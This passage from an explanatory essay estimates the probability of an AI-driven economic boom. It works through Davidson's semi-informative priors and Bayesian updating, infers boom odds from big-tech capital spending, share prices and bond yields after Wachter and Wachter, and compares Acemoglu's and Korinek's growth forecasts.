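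AI research has grown quickly, so a recent year may have had a better chance of producing AGI than a year in the 1960s. Davidson's alternative was to count each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years so far as one trial. He used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much research AGI would take. If it could take ten or ten thousand times the research done so far, an extra thousand researcher-years matter much more early on than later.

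A field whose total research grows by 4 percent a year, about the long-run average for US research, completes about four such trials a year. At 11 percent, the growth rate Davidson assumed for the number of AI researchers up to 2036, it completes more than ten. Each year of AI research would then count as about 2.7 years of research in an ordinary field.

Suppose for simplicity that this was true of all 70 past years and will be true of the next twenty. The record then contains 189 ordinary years of failure, and the next twenty calendar years will contain another 54 ordinary years. With 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of success in those twenty calendar years rises from 5 to 10 percent. The extra past failures lower the estimate a little, because someone who expected a long wait is not very surprised by them, but the extra future trials raise it almost in proportion to their number.

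Computation raises the estimate further. Davidson counted each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system, and every doubling of that amount contains about 70 such trials. He also thought a late start date made more sense for this version. His results of 2021 for the probability of AGI by 2036 were:

| Trial definition | Low (percent) | Central (percent) | High (percent) | High, starting in 2000 (percent) |
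|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Researcher-years | 2 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Computation | 2 | 15 | 22 | 28 |

He combined the three versions, along with a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, into a central estimate of 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other choices that he found plausible gave anything from 1 to 18 percent by 2036. (A guide to the report, Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), gives his first-trial probability as 4 percent, but that is his calendar-year result for 2036.)

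These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In the calendar-year version, six more years without AGI change the annual estimate from 1/364 to 1/370, and the calculation leaves out everything researchers have learned since 2021 about what AI can do. Davidson listed this as a weakness, and thought the method's near-term probabilities were too high for 2021 because the best systems were then nowhere near AGI. A forecaster who uses the method today has to adjust the result for how capable AI systems have become.

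### What a "first trial" could mean

Since 1956, each year's research towards a machine that could do all human work has built on earlier research rather than repeating the same attempt. It is therefore unclear what event a first-trial probability of 1/300 describes, and how anyone could know whether 1/300 is more accurate than 1/100. The difficulty is greater for technological booms in general, because people did not start trying to cause one in any particular year.

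Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a belief about the total time required. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 25 percent chance of success within the first 100 years and a 50 percent chance within the first 299. A forecaster can judge whether those figures are reasonable without imagining any trials. If she sets the first-trial probability this way, counting in months instead of years hardly changes the result.

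Expressing the first-trial probability as the number of years needed for an even chance of success makes it easier to interpret, but not much easier to choose. A forecaster still has to decide what someone in 1956 should have expected, while knowing what has happened since. For example, Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast about AI allowed twenty years. If she takes twenty years as the time needed for an even chance from the start, the first-trial probability is 1/21, and after 70 years without success the chance of success in the next twenty is 18 percent. If she starts with 1/300 instead, that chance is 5 percent. Both calculations use the same 70 failures, so the difference comes entirely from her judgement about what to expect in 1956.

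The assumption of a constant chance of success is doubtful too. If AGI requires several steps in order, success is almost impossible at first, becomes more likely as the steps are completed, and may become less likely again if AGI still hasn't arrived. Davidson compared one such model with his own and found that after a few decades their annual probabilities agreed to within a factor of two. But his version of the multi-step model didn't assume any particular number of remaining steps. Someone who knew that only one step was left, or that ten were, would get a very different answer.

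### When the rate itself is uncertain

All these priors spread belief over many possible rates, which makes the long-run chance of a boom lower than it would be if the forecaster were certain of the average rate. A forecaster who thinks annual probabilities of 0.5 and 7.5 percent are equally likely gives a boom a 44 percent chance over twenty years, compared with 56 percent for one who is certain that the annual probability is 4 percent, the average of the two.

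The two forecasters also learn differently. If twenty years pass without a boom, the one who is certain of 4 percent still believes in 4 percent. The uncertain forecaster asks how likely so quiet a period was under each rate. It had a 90 percent chance under the low rate and 21 percent under the high one, so the low rate now has a weight of 90/(90 + 21), or 81 percent. Her annual estimate is

0.81 × 0.5 + 0.19 × 7.5 ≈ 1.8 percent

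and her chance of a boom in the following twenty years is 23 percent. If 70 quiet years had passed instead, the high rate would have almost no weight left and her annual estimate would be about 0.5 percent.

If booms occur at a constant rate, years without one can only lower the estimated probability of a boom or leave it unchanged, so a long wait is not evidence that a boom is due, though people sometimes argue that it is. The estimate can rise during quiet years if something else, such as research, is building up, but then the research is the evidence and the forecaster should measure it.

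### After the first boom

A first occurrence is much stronger evidence than a quiet year. In Davidson's formula it adds one real success to the v virtual ones, so the estimated rate rises by a factor of about

(v + 1) / v

The first arrival of AGI can happen only once, but booms can recur, as they do in the Wachters' model. The table starts from a first-trial probability of 1/300 and shows the estimated annual probability after 70 years without a boom, and then after a boom in year 71.

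| Virtual successes | After 70 quiet years (percent) | After one boom (percent) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.1 |

The same number, v, controls how far quiet years lower the estimate and how far a boom raises it. Someone who treats 70 years of failure as nearly decisive is using a small v, and would have to raise their estimate several times over after one boom. Someone who barely lowers their estimate after the same 70 years is using a large v, and should raise it only modestly after a boom.

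Jessica Wachter and Yicheng Zhu studied this kind of learning when the true rate can change. Wachter and Zhu (2019), in *Learning with rare disasters*, a working paper that *Quantitative Economics* published in 2025, describe an economy that switches at random between a high-risk and a low-risk state. An investor sees the disasters but never the state. Call her probability of being in the high-risk state q, and the annual rates of disaster in the two states H and L. Three things change q:

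1. While nothing happens, q falls at a rate of (H − L) × q × (1 − q). It falls fastest when she is least certain, with q at one half.
2. When a disaster strikes, q jumps to qH / (qH + (1 − q)L).
3. The state may have switched without her noticing, which pulls q towards the share of time that the economy spends in the high-risk state.

The same formulas apply to booms. Assume for now that the state never switches, the two possible rates are again 7.5 and 0.5 percent, and q starts at 50 percent. A single boom then raises q to 94 percent and the annual estimate from 4 to 7.1 percent, and it takes 37 years without another boom for q to fall back to 50 percent. If the true rate was 0.5 percent all along and the boom was a fluke, even a forecaster who updated correctly would overestimate the chance of another boom for decades. Wachter and Zhu use the same mechanism to explain why the effects of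 financial crises long outlast the crises.

If the economy has a 1 percent chance each year of switching from the low state to the high one, and a 5 percent chance of switching back, q stops falling at about 8 percent, however long the economy goes without a boom. At that level, the chance of an unnoticed switch raises q by as much as another quiet year lowers it. The annual estimate therefore never drops below about 1.1 percent. When the economy can switch states, even a very long record without booms would not justify an estimate close to zero.

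The paper's account of share prices depends on investors' fear of losses, so it applies less easily to booms. It is also uncertain whether real people update in this way. NBER's *Rare Events and Financial Markets*, Wachter's 2020 research summary, leaves this question for future work. A long-lasting jump in expectations after a boom could be correct learning, or it could be an overreaction like the one that leads people to buy flood insurance after a flood. Telling them apart would require comparing the size of the jump with what Bayes' rule allows.

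### Warning signs

Forecasters can also learn from signs that come before a boom. Suppose the probability of a boom starting next year is 1 percent, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that some sign, perhaps a sudden rise in orders for computing equipment, appears before 90 percent of booms but also in 10 percent of other years. The sign is nine times as likely before a boom, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

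1 to 99, times 9 = 9 to 99, or a probability of 8 percent

Counting years may be clearer. In 1,000 years there would be ten booms, nine of them preceded by the sign, and 99 false alarms. Only nine of the 108 years with the sign would therefore lead to a boom. People who hear that the sign appears before 90 percent of booms often conclude that a boom is now 90 percent likely, because they forget how many years have no boom. If the sign does not appear, the probability falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

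For real booms, the ratio of nine is the least reliable part of the calculation. Three frontier booms are too few to measure whether a sign comes before 90 percent of them or 50 percent. False alarms are easier to count, and they matter more. If the sign appeared in 30 percent of ordinary years, the ratio would be three and the probability only 3 percent. Heavy investment came before the collapse of the telecoms firms as well as during the growth of the railways, so investment alone probably has a low ratio.

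Several signs together can be strong evidence, but only if they are independent. A second independent sign with a ratio of nine would raise the odds to 81 to 99, or 45 percent. But if the first sign is a chip maker's sales forecast and the second is a newspaper story based on that forecast, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 8 percent.

Wachter and Zhu's model also includes signs, but in it a sign is evidence about which state the economy is in. Their example is a disaster in another country. For booms, the equivalent would be a jump in productivity abroad, which could raise an American forecaster's estimate of the chance of a boom in many future years, not only the next one.

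### Changes of mind that can be predicted

In the example of the warning sign, the forecaster knows in advance how she will react. The sign appears in 10.8 percent of years and would raise her probability to 8.3 percent. In the other 89.2 percent of years, she would lower it to 0.11 percent. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly the 1 percent she started with. This is true of every correct use of Bayes' rule, because the current probability already takes into account all the evidence that might appear.

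The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* that a person who can predict she will change her mind in a particular direction should make the change now. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI boom by 2046 a probability of 1 percent. She also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that productivity growth will double within three years, and says she would then raise her probability of a boom to 10 percent. Those last two estimates alone imply a probability of at least 3 percent today (30 percent of 10 percent), so either her 1 percent is too low or the 10 percent she plans to adopt is too high.

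The same reasoning limits how often an estimate should change by a large amount. Someone who gives an event a 1 percent chance should think there is at most a 2 percent chance that her estimate will ever reach 50 percent or more before the question is settled. If she can easily imagine it rising that far in the next few years, she really believes the event has more than a 1 percent chance.

The argument concerns the average change in an estimate, and the most likely change can still be predictable. The forecaster who is undecided between 0.5 and 7.5 percent has a 56 percent chance of seeing twenty years without a boom and lowering her annual estimate to 1.8 percent. She shouldn't lower it now, because there is also a 44 percent chance of at least one boom, which would raise her estimate to an average of 6.7 percent. For most rare events, the estimate usually declines slowly, with an occasional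 large jump.

It also applies only to a question that stays the same. "A boom next year" refers to a different year every January, unlike "a boom by 2046", so its probability can rise predictably if research is growing. Karnofsky's forecasts, for example, implied a higher annual probability after 2036 than before. In Wachter and Zhu's model, the investor can predict, on average, only the change that comes from the economy switching between states.

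Carlsmith's advice also assumes that the future change of mind will be reasonable. A forecaster may predict that an impressive demonstration will frighten or excite her into giving a boom a 30 percent chance, even though she already knows roughly what it will show. If that reaction would help her take seriously something she has so far understood only in the abstract, she should raise her estimate today. If it would be only fright or excitement, she should keep her present estimate and write down her reasons so she can reread them after the demonstration.

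## Reading a boom probability from investment and share prices

Counting the years since 1956 gives an annual probability of an AI boom of at most 1.4 percent under the rules of Laplace and Davidson. Wachter and Wachter arrive at 4 percent because they instead use what firms spend on equipment and what investors pay for shares. Economists call it revealed preference when they infer people's beliefs from what they spend instead of what they say. A manager who commits $200 billion to data centres has more to lose from a mistake than someone who answers a survey, but she can still be wrong.

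### From spending to the size of a boom

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output, Y, depends on its productivity, z, and its capital, K, meaning its buildings and equipment:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Doubling both z and capital K doubles output, but doubling K alone raises it by only 26 percent. Each year, with probability p, a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by e^ξ, where ξ measures the size of the boom. Productivity in the other sector doesn't change.

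Firms add capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its cost. For AI capital, Wachter and Wachter put that cost at 40 cents a year per dollar, made up of 15 cents as a return to investors and 25 cents to replace equipment that lasts about four years. After a boom, each dollar of existing equipment earns more than 40 cents a year, so firms build more until the return falls back to that level. In this model, they stop when capital has grown by the same factor as productivity, so a boom that doubles productivity makes firms want twice as much capital. Their spending therefore shows how large they think the boom is.

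The spending figures cover Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 |

If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the firms started with 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Call the boom factor m. From 2024 to 2027 the firms then had to pay for:

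- a last year of replacing the old stock, 0.25 × 620
- expanding the stock to its new size, 620 × (m − 1)
- three years of replacing a quarter of the larger stock, 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m

These add up to the $2,452 billion of spending in those four years if

m = (2452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

The three items come to about $155 billion, $1,047 billion and $1,250 billion, so about half of the money only maintains the larger stock.

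The return that investors require cancels out of this calculation, provided it did not change. If it had fallen from 15 to 10 percent, firms would want 22 percent more capital without any boom, and the factor would drop to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think the required return rose, if anything. Other inputs matter about as much:

| Change to the calculation | Boom factor |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| AI capital wears out at 15 percent a year instead of 25 | 2.2 |
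| Spending in 2027 stays at the 2026 level | 2.4 |
| Firms do most of their expanding late in the period | 3.4 to 5.0 |

The 2027 figure deserves the most suspicion because it makes up 44 percent of the total and Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, leases and financing plans when no firm had published a forecast for that year.

### Two coin flips

Wachter and Wachter model the boom behind this spending as having already happened. They assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. They call 2028 and 2029 the window because firms decide in those years how much to build before knowing the outcome.

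| Scenario | Further booms | Probability (percent) | GDP gain from AI (percent) | AI share of output (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50 | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25 | 58.2 | 38.7 |

The gains are in addition to roughly 19 percent ordinary growth over the seven years to 2030. The gain in the singularity scenario is about 40 percent in the paper's introduction but 58.2 percent in its tables and later text. The moderate gain is small because the AI sector produced only about 3 percent of output before the boom, so increasing the sector's output to 2.7 times its earlier level adds little to the total. The moderate gain is still far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percent in ten years.

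The spending data do not imply the 50 percent probability. Jessica Wachter said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026) that they chose it because nobody knows what will happen, and a coin flip is the most uncertain thing there is. She and her co-author stopped at two years because many industry forecasts run to the early 2030s. They also could not have continued the coin flips forever. A 50 percent chance of multiplying productivity by 2.7 means expected growth of about 85 percent a year, and at a required return of 15 percent, a firm growing that fast would be worth an infinite amount.

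A coin flip has known odds, but here the odds themselves are unknown. Suppose the annual probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. The average is still 50 percent, but the two years tend to turn out alike, so two further booms are much more likely than with a coin flip. The length of the trial also matters, as it did for Laplace's rule. A forecaster who says "nobody knows" about the two years together, instead of about each year, gives at least one boom a 50 percent chance over the two years, or 29 percent a year.

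| Belief about 2029 and 2030 | No boom (percent) | One (percent) | Two (percent) | Average GDP gain (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent each year | 25 | 50 | 25 | 26 |
| Either 10 or 90 percent each year | 41 | 18 | 41 | 30 |
| 50 percent for the two years together | 50 | 41 | 9 | 16 |

All three rows are reasonable ways to express ignorance, yet the chance of the singularity scenario ranges from 9 to 41 percent across them. Wachter's *AI transition calculator* includes a downloadable spreadsheet where readers can enter other odds.

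### Where the 4 percent comes from

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter turn to share prices. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, paid dividends worth 1.06 percent of their share prices a year. Investors could get 2.7 percent above inflation from a thirty-year government bond, and the calculation assumes that they want another 5 percent for the risk of holding shares. This extra return is called the equity premium. The total is close to 8 percent, and if dividends provide only 1 percent, growth in dividends has to provide the rest:

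expected growth = required return − dividend yield ≈ 8 − 1 = 7 percent

In the model, the AI sector grows only through booms, so its expected growth is the annual probability of a boom multiplied by the gain from one, 1.69. Setting that equal to 7 percent gives

p = 0.07 / 1.69 ≈ 4 percent

This step attributes all long-run growth in dividends to AI booms, although dividends grew before AI and would presumably keep growing without it. The 5 percent premium is also an assumption. The paper separately calculates how risky the economy is, and the premiums in its table are all below 5 percent, though shares should earn more than those figures because firms borrow. The dividend yield also leaves out the money companies return by buying back their own shares. The table shows how much each point matters, starting from the unrounded required return of 7.7 percent.

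| Change to the calculation | Annual probability (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| 2 percent of the growth is ordinary growth | 2.7 |
| Equity premium of 3 percent instead of 5 | 2.7 |
| Buybacks worth another 1.5 percent a year | 3.0 |
| Ordinary growth and the lower premium together | 1.6 |

Share prices also determine only the product of a boom's probability and its size. If the boom factor were 2.2 instead of 2.7, the same 7 percent growth would require a probability of almost 6 percent.

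Correcting another problem would raise the estimate. The 7 percent is the expected dividend growth of 500 companies, but the calculation treats it as the growth of the AI sector alone. While that sector makes up 8 percent of output, a 4 percent annual chance of a boom adds only about half a percentage point to the expected growth of the whole economy. Technology firms make up a larger share of the index than of output, which narrows the gap but does not close it. The 4 percent therefore fits a distant future in which AI is nearly the whole economy. If investors expect 7 percent growth well before then, either they think booms are much more likely or they expect growth from something else.

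### The likeliest path and the average path

With a 4 percent chance of a boom each year, the most likely number of booms in twenty years is zero. Average AI productivity still rises to 3.7 times its starting level (1.068²⁰), because a few paths with several booms raise the average.

| Booms in 20 years | Probability (percent) | AI productivity multiplied by | Contribution to the average (percent) |
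|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 37 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.2 | 29 |
| 3 | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| 4 or more | 0.7 | 52 or more | 14 |

A planner deciding how many power stations to build needs the whole distribution of outcomes. The most likely outcome, no further boom, happens less than half the time, and 81 percent of the paths never reach the average level of productivity. The cost of a shortage after two booms may also be very different from the cost of idle capacity after none.

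The gap is just as wide for GDP. In the moderate scenario, AI's contribution stays at about 5 percent without another boom, but the average by 2050 is 30 percent, and about one path in five reaches 58 percent or more. In the singularity scenario, the contribution stays at 58 percent without another boom, but the average is 231 percent, and about one path in five reaches 440 percent or more.

Under such odds, shares whose value depends on booms can look like bad investments for a long time. Jerry Tsai and Jessica Wachter published the original rare-boom model in 2016 to explain why different kinds of shares earn different returns in an economy exposed to both booms and disasters. If a share pays off mainly in a boom, an investor who studies twenty years without one will conclude that the share's buyers overpaid, even if those buyers judged the odds correctly. High prices for AI shares followed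 by ten disappointing years would therefore not prove that the buyers were irrational, which makes the theory hard to test.

### What spending can't separate

Firms also build more when they think a boom is coming. In the model, raising the chance of a boom next year from zero to 50 percent increases the capital they want by 78 percent before anything has happened. So the spending of 2024 to 2027 could reflect a boom that managers think has occurred, one they expect, or some of each. Wachter and Wachter assign all of it to a past boom and acknowledge that anticipation would lower the estimate. Their own equations show by how much:

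| What managers believe | Past boom | Next boom |
|---|---|---|
| A boom has happened and no other is coming | 2.7-fold | None |
| A boom has happened, with a 50 percent chance each year of another of the same size | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| No boom has happened, but there is a 50 percent chance of one next year | None | 4.9-fold |
| No boom has happened, but there is a 10 percent chance of one next year | None | 33-fold |

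All four beliefs would lead firms to want the same amount of capital. The last looks implausible, and a small chance of an ordinary boom can't explain this much construction. But spending alone doesn't determine the probability of a boom, because any probability will fit if the boom is the right size.

Even the size of the boom can be inferred only if the firms are not wasting their money. In the Capitol Forum call, Jessica Wachter agreed that she was assuming from the start that the investments were rational. She defended this by saying that the largest American companies have allocated capital quite successfully over the past twenty years or so. Her interviewer replied that many of them had grown by buying competitors, and that Meta had a record of expensive failures.

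### Bubbles and races

If managers are collectively too optimistic, 2.7 measures their optimism, so the bubble objection is about whether the beliefs that the model recovers are true. Wachter and Wachter accept this objection but add that errors can run the other way, since managers who are cautious or prefer a quiet life invest too little. In the call, Jessica Wachter warned against learning too much from the fibre-optic networks of the 1990s, which did eventually come into use. That is somewhat reassuring for society but less so for this calculation, because fibre laid in 1999 could still carry traffic ten years later, whereas the model assumes that a quarter of AI equipment needs replacing every year.

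The paper's accompanying slides describe the estimate as a lower bound on one page and an upper bound on another. Both can be right. If firms expect more than a bare minimum of profit, the estimate is a lower bound on the boom that would justify their spending, and if they are too optimistic, it is an upper bound on the true gain.

A race for customers could also lead firms to build too much, even if no one misjudged the technology. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that when the winner of a research race takes the whole market, each firm invests as though it might win, and together they invest too much. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm separately, as if each expected to be the sole survivor. The boom factors are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, so every firm still seems to expect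 a large gain.

This reply doesn't work, because comparing a firm's spending with its own past can't distinguish a better technology from a hope of taking business from rivals. If five equal firms shared a market that wasn't growing, and each was convinced that the other four would fail, each would want five times its present capital to serve all the customers. The calculation would then show a fivefold productivity boom at every firm, although productivity had not changed. Wachter and Wachter do acknowledge that if some firms fail, less capital will remain in use and GDP will gain less.

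Market power could make the estimate too low instead. A firm that expects to keep a monopoly holds back supply to keep prices up, so it builds less for a given boom. The model also leaves out the possibility that the firms expect a government rescue, which would let them gamble on a smaller boom.

### The latest company figures

Spending is running slightly ahead of the paper's forecasts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the companies' guidance as of 30 October.

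| Firm | Forecast for 2026 in the paper ($ billion) | Company guidance, October 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 135 | 135–145 |
| Total of the four | 690 | 720–740 |

The four firms spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Oracle plans to spend $92.5 billion in its financial year to May 2027, according to AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), compared with about $68 billion in the paper's calculation for that year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America estimates the large data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If that estimate covers the same five firms and Oracle's 2026 figure is unchanged, the boom factor rises from 2.7 to 2.8.

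A weakness of this method is that higher spending always implies a larger boom, so a growing bubble would look like increasingly good news about productivity. To learn whether the managers are right about the boom, a forecaster has to look at what the equipment earns.

Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the firms' earnings would have to grow roughly 2.7-fold by 2030, which is about 18 percent a year from 2024. According to LaC News24, combined net profit at seven large technology companies was 20.8 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth would be fast enough if it lasted, but the seven include Apple, and their profits also come from phones, shopping and advertising. Firms also spread the cost of the new equipment over several years, so most of it has not yet been deducted from profits.

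The strain appears sooner in cash flow. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over in the third quarter of 2025 after paying for operations and investment. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Large technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3 percent in a day, according to AktienCheck. Microsoft's share price barely moved, and it was the only one of the four big spenders with cash left over.

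Shareholders who believed in the boom as firmly as the managers should have welcomed the spending. Share prices also fell for other reasons, including slower growth in Google's search business, so the falls don't reflect only shareholders' views on AI. Even so, the model takes the size of the boom from managers and its later probability from shareholders. This assumes that the two groups hold the same beliefs, but their beliefs apparently differed in the autumn of 2026.

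### When a boom hurts the people who own shares

Investors may also pay a high price for AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a boom that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the share going to the typical investor, who loses income from work. Her consumption falls by a quarter. AI shares pay out 3.2 times as much after such a boom, and other shares only 1.2 times as much. She therefore buys AI shares as insurance, and like most insurance, they cost more than their expected payout.

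| Annual probability of the boom (percent) | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |

A 1 percent probability is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others, relative to dividends. After losing a quarter of her consumption, the investor values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before, so the 1 percent chance counts in prices almost as if it were 3 percent. In the calculation Wachter and Wachter use for interest rates, a boom makes investors richer, so an extra dollar is worth less to them. With their middle value for dislike of risk, a 4 percent chance counts in prices for only about 0.6 percent once AI has taken over the economy.

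The same share price can reflect a small probability of a boom that investors dread or a much larger probability of one they welcome. Converting prices into a probability therefore requires an assumption about who gains from the boom, which can't be inferred from the prices themselves.

Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, generated nearly all of his paper with AI agents and says so in a preface he wrote himself. He reports that one proposition, about when households would choose to block AI, is wrong as written. The prices in the bottom row follow from the model's equations, but they depend on round numbers, such as the halving of the investor's share, that he chose for illustration rather than estimated.

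### Interest rates

Government bond yields offer evidence of what investors expect from AI, without requiring us to decide which companies will profit. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they would have less reason to save for the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in an online post that they later turned into a research paper. They noted that real rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly underestimating it.

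The argument is stronger against a near-certain boom than against a modest probability of one. Suppose real interest rates rise one for one with expected growth, and investors consider a scenario in which growth is 8 percentage points faster than usual for the last twenty of the next thirty years.

| Probability that investors give the scenario (percent) | Rise in the thirty-year real rate (percentage points) |
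|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.3 |

A thirty-year real interest rate of 2.7 percent is hard to reconcile with investors being sure of explosive growth. But it can't rule out a 10 percent chance, because the 0.3-point rise which that chance would imply is hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in government borrowing, inflation and central-bank policy.

Wachter and Wachter find small effects even when booms are fairly likely, because people also save more when the future is uncertain. With their middle value for risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises only from 3.6 percent without AI to 4.2 percent in the singularity scenario. The equity premium rises by 0.6 points in that scenario, compared with about 3 points in the extreme case where AI is the whole economy. They also note that faster growth makes government debt easier to repay, which could lower the yield on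 US government bonds by 0.2 to 0.4 points and hide much of the rise in the safe rate.

Economists don't agree on whether the prospect of AI raises or lowers interest rates. Caleb Maresca of New York University published a model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) in which rates rise before AI arrives. His later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between households. In that model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe rate falls to near zero and the equity premium climbs from 6 to over 20 percent. Maresca advises caution in treating bond yields as a forecast of AI.

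Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that economic growth takes different forms. Having more of the same goods makes an extra dollar less valuable in the future, as the interest-rate argument requires. But a new medical treatment that adds ten healthy years might make that dollar more valuable, and people would save to afford the treatment.

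Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. In Maresca's later model, the same fall could mean investors had become more confident of a boom. The finding is evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but poor evidence of what they concluded about it.

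### What this implies for a year of 10 percent growth

Bonds are of almost no use in the running example, because a single year of 10 percent growth would barely change anyone's income over thirty years. We can learn more from the investment model, although Wachter and Wachter did not design it for this question.

In the model, AI output rises by 93 percent in the year of a boom, before firms have added any capital. If the present boom is real and no other comes before then, the AI sector will make up about 7 percent of output in 2030, allowing for ordinary growth elsewhere. One further boom would then add about 6 points to ordinary growth of 2.5 percent, leaving total growth below the 10 percent threshold. A second would start with the AI sector at 12 to 16 percent of output and take growth past the threshold. In this example, growth therefore passes 10 percent by 2046 only if two further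 booms occur by then.

Wachter and Wachter say they compress their booms into a single year for simplicity, but real booms take longer. If each gain takes four years, the example requires three further booms, or two within about two years of each other.

| Chance of further booms | Example comes true if gains arrive in one year (percent) | If gains take four years (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent in 2029 and in 2030, then 4 percent a year | about 50 | about 35 |
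| 4 percent a year from 2029 | 16 | about 6 |
| 2.7 percent a year from 2029 | 8 | about 3 |

The large figures in the top row depend on the coin flips, which are assumed rather than taken from market data. The other rows use probabilities taken from share prices, so they are subject to all the doubts about ordinary growth, the equity premium and the size of the AI sector. Every figure also assumes that the present boom is real. A forecaster who gives that even odds, and thinks the example impossible otherwise, would halve every figure. The lower two rows would then range from about 1.5 to 8 percent, compared with about 2 percent from the count of past booms in leading economies.

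## Comparing growth models and expert forecasts that disagree

Economists who model AI publish the reasoning behind their forecasts, so we can look for the step where they disagree. We can't do that with forecasts inferred from share prices and spending plans. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, expects AI to raise US productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. In scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, growth reaches 18 percent a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*.

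Korinek and Suh get that figure by assuming that AI can do all human work within twenty years, as Tom Cunningham notes in his collection of growth forecasts, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Acemoglu does not make this assumption. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they are answers to different questions.

### Splitting a forecast into capability and growth

A forecast of fast growth contains a forecast about what AI will be able to do and another about what the economy will do with it:

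chance of fast growth = chance of the capability × chance of fast growth if it arrives + chance that it doesn't arrive × chance of fast growth anyway

Suppose fast growth is out of the question without the capability. Two forecasters can then give almost the same total for opposite reasons:

| | Capability arrives (percent) | Fast growth if it does (percent) | Fast growth overall (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
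| Doubts the technology | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Doubts the economics | 90 | 5 | 4.5 |

If the capability arrives, the forecaster who doubted the technology should raise her probability of a boom to 50 percent, while the one who doubted the economics should barely change hers. Someone who has asked both forecasters only for their overall probability of a boom will not expect these different updates.

The split works only if both parts refer to the same capability. "AI that can do all office work" is a much lower bar than "AI that can also run a factory", and a forecaster who switches between them can make fast growth seem more likely than she believes it is.

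### Adding up the tasks

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate uses the accounting rule that when AI makes a task cheaper, the economy gains roughly the saving multiplied by the task's share of total costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his four inputs. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 percent of GDP, and firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those. AI then saves 27 percent of the labour cost, which is 53.5 percent of the total cost.

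productivity gain = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66 percent over ten years

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got an estimate ten times as large, because they used a higher value for each of its inputs.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, build a fuller model of the US economy around a similar sum. They describe three scenarios to 2030 but don't assign them probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published the paper.

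| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
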